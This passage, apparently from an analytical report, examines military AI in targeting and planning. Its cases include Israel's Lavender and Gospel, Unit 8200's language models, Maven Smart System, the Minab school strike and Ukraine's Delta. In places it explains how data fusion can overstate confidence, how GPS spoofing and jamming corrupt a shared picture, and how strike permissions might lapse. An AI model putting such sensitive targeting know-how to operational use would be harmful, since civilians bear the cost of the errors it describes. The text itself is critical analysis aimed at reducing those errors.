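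Misidentification is only part of the danger to civilians. The officers said the military preferred to strike junior militants at home, usually at night, and that a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a marked person arrived. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but warned that phone location data is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a building. Two of Abraham's sources said commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under such a rule, Lavender would have led to strikes that killed whole families even if it had never misidentified anyone.

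### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends structures as targets. The Washington Post described it as an umbrella system that draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms. Some of them search images, as the previous section described. One looks through satellite pictures for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Others deal with people, since Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants, so an error about a person can lead it to recommend the wrong building.

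The system's effect on the number of targets is well documented, partly because Israeli commanders publicized it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day once the military activated it in 2021. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the air force ran out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the air force struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

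No error rate for Gospel is public, and one would be hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct recommendation. The military said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. A former intelligence official told +972 that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can. If any link to Hamas were enough, nearly every building a program proposed could count as correct, and commanders would learn little about which ones mattered militarily.

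Former officials told the Post that analysts could open the data behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether an algorithm or a person had produced it.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces reject much of this. Their official explanation, last updated in October 2026, calls it completely false that these systems select targets autonomously or are used to strike targets unlawfully (IDF, 2024).

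| Question | Officers who spoke to journalists | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A model that scores nearly everyone in Gaza | A database that links existing intelligence on militants |
| Does a listing make someone a target? | For junior militants early in the war, in effect yes | No, it can never be the sole basis |
| Who checks? | Often one officer, briefly | An analyst, then an authorised intelligence officer, then a commander |
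| How does the military weigh civilian harm? | By a preset number of acceptable deaths | Separately for each strike |

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support the military's version. They call the tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

On the first question, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre has undercut the military's official description. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him telling a public conference about a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. In Abraham's transcript of a lecture, he added that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, which makes the system a scoring model. He did not call it Lavender, so the military's description could be true of a database by that name if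 a separate program does the scoring, but the military would still be scoring people.

The dispute over checking is harder to settle because the military describes its procedures, while the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. The rule that a human must always identify the target doesn't contradict the officers' testimony, because an analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally complied. The officers are also anonymous and saw only parts of the system. Strike files that recorded the score, the other intelligence and the time spent on review would resolve most of the disagreement, but Israel has not released them.

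In September 2026, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel as well as earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The added testimony makes the original account harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few officers, but it doesn't prove how often checks lapsed. The military maintains that its tools have, if anything, reduced collateral damage, but it has published no comparison of strikes made with and without them.

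### Models trained on intercepted conversations

Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian from March 2025, reported that the training data contained about 100 billion words of Arabic. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so the unit wanted ordinary phone calls, including those with no intelligence value. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation's sources did not know whether anyone had used it.

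Such a model would let an officer ask whether two people had ever met and get an answer in sentences. Ori Goshen, whose company's employees worked on the project as reservists, warned that these answers often make no sense. A commander can see the cut-off for a score and raise it, but a fluent, false answer about one person gives no sign that it is wrong, and the officer would have to go back to the original calls to catch the error.

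Smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank, where they transcribed and translated calls and picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation. One source said the military had used such models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Intelligence sources worried less about accuracy there than about the number of arrests, since a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone without charge. But the Washington Post reported that an internal audit had found some Arabic-language tools didn't understand important slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as a code for a bomb, and one system couldn't distinguish those calls from calls about the fruit.

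The military said only that professionals oversee a rigorous process to ensure accurate intelligence. Such tools have plenty of data to draw on. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a system that became operational in 2022 let Unit 8200 store a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and three sources from the unit said the system had helped to prepare air strikes.

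### Raven Sentry and the prediction of attacks

Raven Sentry, a model that US intelligence officers built in Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020, scored places rather than people. It estimated the risk of an insurgent attack on a district or provincial centre. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who served in the intelligence headquarters there, described it in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. American troops were leaving, and many of their intelligence sources were going with them, so a small team worked with private companies on a model that needed only unclassified data. The model learned from records of past attacks, and its inputs included weather, calendar events, news and social media reports, commercial satellite images, and activity near mosques and known staging areas.

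Analysts responded to a warning by pointing classified sensors at the place to look more closely, so a false alarm mostly wasted surveillance time. The labels were also better than Lavender's, because an attack on a district centre is a clear event that the team could usually confirm or rule out within days.

Spahr reported that the model reached about 70 percent accuracy by October 2020, similar to human analysts but much faster. The Economist explained that when the model gave its highest probability of attack, 80 to 90 percent, an attack followed 70 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is therefore the precision of the model's highest-probability warnings, and it leaves out the attacks the model failed to predict. It also shows that those probabilities were somewhat too high. The figure is hard to judge without a simple method for comparison. Insurgents attacked some districts repeatedly,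 so always predicting attacks in the previous month's worst districts might have done fairly well.

Successful warnings complicate the count further, because an alert would look like a false alarm if a garrison responded and the insurgents stayed away as a result. A trial could have measured this by withholding some warnings at random, but few commanders would agree to leave their soldiers unwarned. The American withdrawal in August 2021 ended the project before anyone could test it over a longer period.

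### Whether resemblance is evidence about a person

Human Rights Watch objects to suspicion scores on principle as well as for their errors. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, but a model like Lavender rates people as suspicious because they share traits with militants, including traits that are neither illegal nor threatening.

Suppose 90 of every 100 men with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are militants. The other ten get the same score because they have the same pattern, so the score can't distinguish them from the militants. An intercepted call in which one of the men arranges to collect a rocket does help identify him as a militant, because the call would probably not exist if he were a civilian.

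Defenders of the software reply that human analysts also infer membership from patterns, and do it worse when tired or angry. The senior officer who spoke to Abraham said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The reply has some merit. Before the Kabul strike, American analysts wrongly took a car's model and movements as signs of an attacker, without help from any algorithm. Even the rocket call is only probabilistic evidence, since the analyst may have misheard it or attributed it to the wrong man.

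But this is a reason to compare people and software on the same cases, and what little is known of such comparisons does not favour the software. One Israeli audit found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been, according to the Post. Errors in software can also affect more people. An analyst who wrongly distrusts men who change phones may misjudge a few dozen people, while a model with the same fault applies it to the whole population at once.

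Much depends on how people use the score. If analysts use it to decide which file to open first, a weak resemblance can be useful, as it was for Raven Sentry, because they then look for evidence about the particular person or place. One of the Post's sources said Lavender's output was also meant to be followed by intelligence work. Early in the war, he said, the military cut that work in half, which he thought acceptable, and then sometimes skipped it entirely.

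## Combining many sources into one picture

Before the war, Israel required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. This rule could protect people only if the two pieces were independent. If two informants repeat the same rumour, the second adds almost nothing. Software that combines reports has this problem on a larger scale, because it may draw on hundreds of sources, some of which copy from one another.

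Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where and what it is doing. Staffs used to do most of this work by hand. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people had spent 97 percent of their time putting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are from memory rather than measured, but they help explain why armed forces wanted software for the job.

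### From separate reports to a track

Suppose a drone crew, a ground radar and an observer with a radio all report a lorry near the same town. Fusion software turns their reports into a single track in five steps.

1. It aligns times and coordinates. A lorry driving at 40 km/h covers more than three kilometres in five minutes, so the software has to estimate where an earlier sighting would put the lorry now. It also converts every position to one coordinate system. In eastern Ukraine, the same latitude and longitude can mark points more than 100 metres apart on a Soviet-era military map and in GPS.
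2. It decides which reports concern the same object. To do this, it compares the distance between two positions with the error expected in each, and checks whether speed, direction and type agree. In heavy traffic, several lorries may fit a report equally well.
3. It updates the track. Each new report shifts the estimated position and speed, and accurate sources shift it more than poor ones. Between reports, the software projects the track forward and lets the uncertainty grow.
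4. It infers identity and activity. Video of a lorry with a crane and an intercepted call about shells might together suggest an ammunition delivery, which neither would show alone.
5. It attaches a source and an age to each piece of information, so that users can see who reported it and when.

The judgement about the white Corolla in Kabul probably went wrong at the second step. The fifth step is easy to neglect because the map looks the same without it.

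### What a second report adds

Suppose the radar puts the lorry exactly at a crossroads, with a standard error of 100 metres, and the drone puts it 150 metres further east, with a standard error of 50 metres. A standard error is the typical size of a source's mistakes, and about two thirds of them are smaller. For simplicity, the example considers only the east–west direction.

The software first checks whether both reports could be about the same lorry. The gap between two such reports has a standard error of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The actual gap of 150 metres is only 1.3 times the standard error, so a single lorry could easily have produced both reports. If the gap were 600 metres, the software should start a second track.

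It then weights each report by its inverse variance, which is one divided by the square of the standard error:

- Weight of the radar report: 1 ÷ 100² = 0.0001
- Weight of the drone report: 1 ÷ 50² = 0.0004
- Combined position: (0.0001 × 0 + 0.0004 × 150) ÷ 0.0005 = 120 metres east
- Combined standard error: 1 ÷ √0.0005 ≈ 45 metres

The drone report gets 80 percent of the weight. Adding the radar report still cuts the standard error from 50 metres to 45.

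The formula holds only if the two sources' errors are independent. A headquarters might forward the drone report under its own name, and the software might treat the copy as a new measurement. It would then calculate a standard error of about 35 metres from the two copies alone, although nobody has looked at the lorry again.

The damage is greater when the software estimates what the lorry is. Suppose one lorry in 100 in the area carries a rocket launcher, and a certain kind of report is 20 times as likely for a launcher as for an ordinary lorry. One such report raises the probability that the lorry carries a launcher from 1 percent to 17 percent. The table shows what happens if the software counts the same report again.

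| Times the software counts one report | Standard error it calculates | Probability of a launcher it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Once (correct) | 50 m | 17% |
| Twice | 35 m | 80% |
| Three times | 29 m | 99% |

Double counting distorts the stated confidence in a position more than the position itself. If the software combines the radar report with two copies of the drone report, the estimate moves from 120 metres to 133. Its true standard error is about 46 metres, hardly worse than before, but the software would show 33 metres. If a house stands 80 metres east of the estimated position, an officer deciding whether to fire would see a chance of under 1 percent that the lorry is at least that far east, when the real chance is about 4 percent.

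Developers can guard against this by recording where every report began and discarding repeats. This works only if the record stays with the report each time someone forwards, summarises or retypes it. If the origin is unknown, they can use a cautious method called covariance intersection, which stays valid however much the reports overlap. In the example, it would leave the standard error at 50 metres. But it also loses the improvement that an independent radar report would have brought.

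### How Maven Smart System joins its sources

The best documented system of this kind is Maven Smart System, which puts data from different sources on one map. According to CSIS, before the Pentagon had it, many sensors produced data in custom formats, and analysts consulted several disconnected systems, sometimes working from printouts collected at different places.

A system that combines many sources needs a common data model, a shared set of definitions that developers translate every source into. A radar operator's "contact" and an image detector's box both become object entries with the same fields for position, time and type. Users can then search these entries together, and other programs can use them without a separate translation for each sensor.

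At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. These are feeds, and the number of independent sources could be much smaller, because two feeds may pass on the same satellite image or the same old entry from an intelligence database.

The map shows possible targets that computer vision has detected, including any errors in those detections. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target and sees a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Removing that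 work prevents some transcription errors, but each handover had also given another person a chance to notice a mistake.

Maven also includes tools based on large language models. According to Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS, Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own data and tools. With Maven Logic, staff can build their own language-model functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has supplied these abilities, but the Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to remove it in a dispute covered in a later section.

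A written summary can hide the fact that reports share an origin more thoroughly than a map can. If a model summarizes ten reports by saying what "multiple sources" indicate, the reader can't tell whether ten people saw something or one person's report arrived ten times. To find out, someone would have to read the original reports, which the summary would need to link to each statement.

### Money, users and official status

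The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for Maven Smart System in May 2024, worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*. The higher ceiling allows the Pentagon to buy more, but an Army official said at the time that nobody had yet decided on any purchases.

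The fivefold rise in users between May 2025 and September 2026 may partly reflect a change in what was counted, because DefenseScoop described the earlier number as active Maven users across more than 35 software tools. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military uses Maven in all its combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations by region or function.

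In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote in a memo that Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. He also ordered its oversight to move entirely to the department's AI office. The 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform. CSIS gives no separate figure for Maven.

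Both are part of a larger plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the American services and their allies. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that plan and had not set out how to track progress towards concrete goals. The office also found duplicated work between the services and restrictive rules on data. Such rules can stop one service from releasing radar data to another even when software can translate the format.

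### What Maven's performance figures measure

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The figures that CSIS and others cite measure speed, volume and staffing, so they cannot support the claim about rigor and judgment.

| Figure | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell supported by more than 2,000 | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023–24 | How many targets were correct |
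| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Reports on the 2026 Iran war | How many the software found, and how many staff had prepared beforehand |
| Targeting ten times faster with computer vision, and another five times with language models | An unnamed NGA official in Manson's book | How anyone measured it |

The staffing comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes closest to a measured result. According to the assessment, the 2003 cell is widely seen as the most efficient in American history. Even half the reported saving in staff would matter a great deal to an army. But the 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the 20 people worked in an exercise, where organisers know where the targets are and can limit how much the other side hides, deceives and jams. The 20 also depended on people who labelled images, maintained data feeds and built models, and the comparison omits their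 number.

The figure of 1,000 targets is harder to interpret because reports differ on what it counts. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces it to the Washington Post, which counted targets struck and partly credited AI. The Decoder reports instead that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A planned air campaign normally opens with targets that staff have studied for months or years, so software could have sorted and scheduled a thousand of them without discovering any.

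The number of aircraft and missiles also limits how much a force can strike in a day. To show what Maven contributed, the Pentagon would have to separate the targets Maven found from those it only processed, and estimate how many the staff could have handled without it. The Pentagon would also have to report how many of the 1,000 targets matched their descriptions on the target list.

### The school in Minab

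The targets struck on the first day, 28 February 2026, included at least one school, the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, which Tomahawk missiles hit that morning. Iranian authorities said that more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Other Iranian counts go up to 175.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and stood less than 100 yards from the base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field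 painted on the asphalt.

People briefed on the US military's preliminary inquiry told the New York Times in March that the US strike on a school in Iran was a targeting mistake (also published in The Irish Times as *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says*, 2026). They said the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, had labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the information, or whether the agency had a newer version.

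Other reports add details that are not fully consistent. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building had been an approved target, identified as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list and did not know whether officials had confused the two. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets.

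In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published by the anti-war news site Antiwar.com. It also found that American forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Ynetnews; the New York Times account omits this finding.

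A report about a commander and an outdated label could both have contributed. If new intelligence placed him at the naval base, and an old record still listed the school building as part of that base, someone could have linked the new report to the wrong building. This is only a possibility, because no published finding describes the steps in that much detail.

The American military has accepted less. Admiral Brad Cooper told a congressional committee in May that he and his staff had reviewed 39 reported strikes on schools and health facilities. He said Minab was the only one that "correlated" with an American strike, but described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March,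 according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). It had released no findings by mid-September, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

### Whether AI played a part

The accounts from March 2026 do not establish that AI caused the mistake. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that investigators were then examining whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were to blame. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the Times that this was "unlikely" and that human error was the more probable cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans.

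In Air Force Times' summary of their explanation, people had curated stale data and fed it to the Maven targeting platform. If that is right, no model invented the target, but Maven may still have contributed to the strike by passing on a human mistake. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, leaves open whether Maven or a similar tool used the old label, but warns that such a tool could have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

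A machine-learning model could have misread an image or moved the building up a ranked list. Ordinary database software, with no machine learning in it, could have copied the label from one system to another. A program capable of noticing the sports field may also never have examined the site. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities with a history of the target record that shows who entered the label, which systems copied it and who opened it before the strike.

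Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress in September that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An audit of a fusion system has to cover the data as well as the model.

### How an old label survives new data

Fusion software handles moving and fixed objects differently. When nobody has seen a lorry for ten minutes, the software widens the area where it might be. A building doesn't move, so its position doesn't become less certain with time, but a database can easily treat the building's use as permanent too, even though that can change.

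Suppose analysts last identified the 1,000 buildings on a target list ten years ago, and 1 percent of such buildings change use each year. About 96 will have changed by now. The rate is invented, and many of the changed buildings would be empty or still military. But an error that seems negligible over one year becomes serious over ten, particularly if a force plans to strike the whole list in a day.

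New data can make an old label look current. A new satellite image shows that the building still stands, so the software matches the image to the existing record by position and updates the date of the last observation. If the database keeps only one date per record, users will see a date from this year beside an identification made before the wall went up. To prevent this, the record needs separate dates for the building's position and its use, and the date for its use should change only when someone has checked it.

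Copying produces the same unearned confidence as in the lorry example. A label might pass from an intelligence database to a target list, a map and a strike folder. An officer who finds it in all four may think four sources agree, when three were copied from the first. Several people can likewise approve a target without adding a check if they all consult the same record, however much time they have. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who relied on the agency's classification would not have discovered the error at Minab.

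This problem predates Maven. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The analyst's note from 2019, if anything, supports connecting more systems, because a link to the target database could have shown the warning alongside the target.

A link would not have shown which entry was correct, though. Software that favours the most common entry would have kept the official label, because many copies of it would have outnumbered one analyst's note. A safer rule would suspend a target whenever there is an unresolved conflict about the building's use, until someone has reviewed it. This rule would produce false alarms, and an adversary who learned of it could plant conflicting information to protect real military sites. For fixed targets chosen long before a war, staff would usually have time to resolve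 these conflicts.

The checking need not take long. The school's conversion was visible in commercial satellite images and public mapping data, according to Just Security. At ten minutes per target, 20 people could compare 1,000 fixed targets with recent images and public maps in a little over eight hours. Change detection software could help by putting the most altered sites first. Whether AI is used for such checks would be a better test of whether it protects civilians than a count of targets per day.

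### Ukraine's Delta and NATO's version of Maven

Ukraine built its own fusion system, Delta, partly in wartime. It grew out of work by Aerorozvidka, a volunteer drone group, and the defence ministry later took it over. Soldiers use Delta on laptops, tablets and phones to see a map of enemy and friendly forces. The map combines information from drones, ground observers and other sensors with intelligence from partner countries. In February 2023 the government formally approved the system for the armed forces and allowed its cloud components to run outside Ukraine, out of reach of Russian missiles.

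NATO instead bought an existing product. In 2025 it signed a deal with Palantir for Maven Smart System NATO, which supports Allied Command Operations, the alliance's strategic military command, DefenseScoop reported. Buying was much quicker than building, but it leaves NATO dependent on an American company for changes to the software. Ukraine controls Delta's development, and its front-line units can report problems to developers in their own country, but Ukraine also has to maintain the system during a war.

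Both have to handle reports that share an origin, though the problem takes a different form in each. Many Ukrainian units may watch the same drone video, and if two of them each enter the tank they see, Delta has to identify the two entries as the same tank. Since both entries come from the same footage, a mistake about the tank's type is likely to appear in both.

Secrecy makes this harder in NATO. Members often remove source details before they share intelligence, so two countries might each pass on a report from the same informant and no one at NATO headquarters could see the connection. Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature handles requests to release information to partners and includes a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search. CSIS expects such automation to speed up sharing with allies. Faster sharing will also spread duplicates faster unless each report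 keeps some mark of its origin. An anonymous code attached to the original report could identify forwarded copies without naming the source, but it wouldn't help if two agencies had questioned the same person separately.

No public test compares the accuracy of the two systems. Soldiers have used Delta through years of fighting against an opponent that jams and hacks, which is good evidence that they find it usable under pressure, but much weaker evidence of how often entries on its map are wrong.

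### When jamming or a cyberattack cuts the links

A shared picture depends on data links, and an opponent will try to break them. *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council (Daniels, 2026), advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. Jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites could all cause this. Connections can also fail without an attack. When the Starlink satellite internet service failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front.

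When a link fails, a unit usually keeps its last copy of the map, which grows less accurate while looking much the same. Suppose the estimated position of the lorry from the earlier example has a standard error of 45 metres when the link goes down. If its estimated speed is wrong by 2 metres a second, the position will be wrong by another 1,200 metres after ten minutes, even if the driver never turns. Users may aim at an empty stretch of road if the map still shows the lorry as a sharp dot, so good software would draw a growing circle around the symbol or remove the symbol after a set time.

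Units that lose contact also build separate pictures from their own sensors. When the link returns, the software has to merge them, and one tank may appear as two. If a sighting from 10:00 arrives at 10:20, the software has to add it to the track at 10:00, or the lorry will seem to jump backwards. A unit may also receive its own earlier report back as part of a neighbour's track and count it as new evidence. Engineers call this data incest, and it produces the same false precision as in the 35-metre example, even though nobody copied a report by hand.

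False data can do more harm than missing data. An opponent who transmits counterfeit GPS signals can shift the position a drone reports while its receiver still reports a small margin of error. Inverse-variance weighting would then give the false position most of the weight because it appears the most precise. Comparing the reported position with landmarks in the drone's video, or with readings from a motion sensor that doesn't use GPS, can expose the shift.

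An intruder with a stolen password could see the whole picture or add forces that don't exist. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers had sent Delta's users messages urging them to update their security certificates. The messages led to malware that stole data. Collecting everything in one place makes a system more useful to a thief as well as to its owners, so one account should not give access to the entire map.

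AI can reduce some of these losses. Daniels describes autonomous systems that keep following a target after losing contact with their operator, and decision support tools that help troops piece together an incomplete picture. But he finds that the technology has advanced faster than the testing and training troops need to trust it, and he recommends testing it in battlefield conditions that its training did not cover. The report's funders include companies that sell AI to armed forces, although more testing would place demands on those companies too. A useful trial would cut the links without warning, feed in some false positions, and measure how often units notice that their picture is wrong.

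Corrections are the most dangerous messages to lose. Suppose analysts discover that a building on a target list has become a school and remove it from the central database. A unit that lost its connection an hour earlier still has the old list and may still have authority to strike. Commanders can reduce this risk by setting a time when permission to strike a fixed target expires. After that, a disconnected unit must check the site with its own sensors or hold fire. A short time limit protects civilians better, but it also lets an opponent stop a planned attack by jamming the link until the permission expires.

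## Generating and comparing plans

Planners use a shared map of where forces are to draw up courses of action, which are candidate plans that state which forces do what, when and where. A commander then chooses one. Software can now produce such plans in seconds, but their quality depends on which part of the planning the software did and what data it had.

Planning has four steps, which suit different kinds of software.

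| Step | Typical question | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| State goals and constraints | What must we achieve, by when, and what may we not do? | Language models can pull tasks and deadlines out of long orders, but commanders set the priorities |
| Generate courses of action | What are several different ways to do it? | Language models for varied ideas, optimisation for combinations of known options |
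| Check feasibility | Is there enough fuel, and can the crews use these weapons? | Calculation and simulation |
| Compare and choose | Which plan is best, and which risks are acceptable? | Optimisation if one number captures what matters, otherwise wargames and human judgement |

An optimiser searches the options that meet fixed limits, called constraints, for the one that scores best on a formula, called the objective. It needs numbers for everything, but with them it can often prove that no other plan scores better. A language model can work from a rambling order or a spoken briefing and suggest an approach that nobody had listed, but its plan isn't guaranteed to meet constraints such as leaving enough fuel for the flight home. The two work well together. The language model can draft the constraints for an officer to correct, then write up the plan that the optimiser finds.

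An essay on planning teams in War on the Rocks describes language models as most obviously valuable for divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas before narrowing them down. A planner at US Forces Japan, also writing in War on the Rocks, used the models in live campaign planning. He found that they greatly reduced the effort of drafting and revising a coherent plan but couldn't determine which objective to sacrifice when a force can't meet them all. An optimiser can't determine that either, because it applies whatever priorities the staff has written into the formula.

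### Three aircraft and three stations

Suppose three support aircraft must each fly to a different station, with these travel times in minutes:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Aircraft B | 11 | 40 | 45 |
| Aircraft C | 30 | 35 | 20 |

A hurried planner might pick the shortest time in the table, then the shortest of those still available. This sends A to station 1 (10 minutes) and C to station 3 (20 minutes), which leaves B with station 2 (40 minutes), for a total of 70 minutes. The best plan swaps the stations of A and B. This adds 2 minutes to A's flight but cuts B's by 29, so the total falls to 12 + 11 + 20 = 43 minutes.

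There are six ways to assign three aircraft to three tasks, and a person can check them all. With ten aircraft and ten tasks there are about 3.6 million ways, and with twenty of each about 2.4 quintillion. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to find the best assignment without checking every one, and a laptop can do it for twenty aircraft in a fraction of a second. Real air planning is harder, because an aircraft may fly twice in a day, meet a tanker or wait for an escort. For such problems, an optimiser may stop at a plan that is provably within a few percent of the best.

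"Best" here means the lowest total travel time, with every minute counted equally. If soldiers at station 1 were under fire, the 70-minute plan would bring them help one minute sooner but delay help to station 2 by 28 minutes. It would be the better plan only if a minute at station 1 mattered more than 28 times as much as a minute at station 2.

The objective also ignores danger. Suppose A's route to station 2 passes an air-defence battery. If planners forbid that route, the best remaining plan is the 70-minute one that the hurried planner found. If they instead count the danger as extra minutes, the optimiser will still send A past the battery unless the penalty exceeds 27 minutes. A commander has to decide how many minutes of delay the crew's safety is worth, because no calculation can determine it. A planner who sets the penalty without asking is making that decision in the commander's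 place.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The American military solves a far larger version of this problem every day of an air campaign, through a joint air tasking cycle that routinely handles hundreds of targets. Planners match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft and each aircraft to a crew, then add escorts, jamming aircraft, tankers, radio frequencies and call signs. They must also keep the flights from conflicting. The cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War.

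In a July 2026 study for CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined what software could take over at each stage of the cycle. The systems they propose don't exist, and the savings are their estimates, not test results.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Work | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Turn the commander's guidance into priorities | Outside the study |
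| Target development | 60–36 | Produce a ranked list of targets | Replace spreadsheets and slides with one shared database |
| Weaponeering | Within 48–18 | Choose weapons for each target and units to deliver them | Gather the information, but leave the judgement to experienced planners |
| Allocation | Within 48–18 | Assign and schedule all the aircraft | Automate most of it |
| Order production | 18–12 | Write the detailed orders | Automate most of it, including versions for allies |
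| Execution and assessment | From 0 | Fly the missions and judge the results | Outside the study |

Allocation is the stage that most resembles the three-aircraft problem, and delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS routinely solve similar scheduling problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco infer from an older Air Force study that allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours. They estimate that software could produce a schedule in minutes, and that the stage might take a few hours with human review and revision.

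Faster scheduling would help most with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. If a commander wants to add a target after that, planners have to take aircraft from another mission, which may change the refuelling, escorts and timing of several others. A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, but they can't strike dozens. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to strike targets that his staff had already prepared.

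The study counts 60 of the 72 hours as work that software could accelerate. That is the sum of the stages' lengths (24, 30 and 6 hours), but the stages overlap and together take only 48 hours. Guidance at the start takes another 12 hours, and the first flights begin 12 hours after the order is finished. Even if software completed the overlapping stages instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours unless commanders and flying units also changed how they work.

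A single database would also remove a source of dangerous errors. Commands now often edit separate copies of the target list, partly because of secrecy rules, so a planner may be using an outdated list even when every data link works. But a shorter cycle leaves less time for someone to notice that the database itself is wrong, as it was about the school in Minab. Commanders could use some of the saved hours to check targets, though the study warns that they may feel pressure to cut both time and people instead.

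### Ammunition resupply and the missing data

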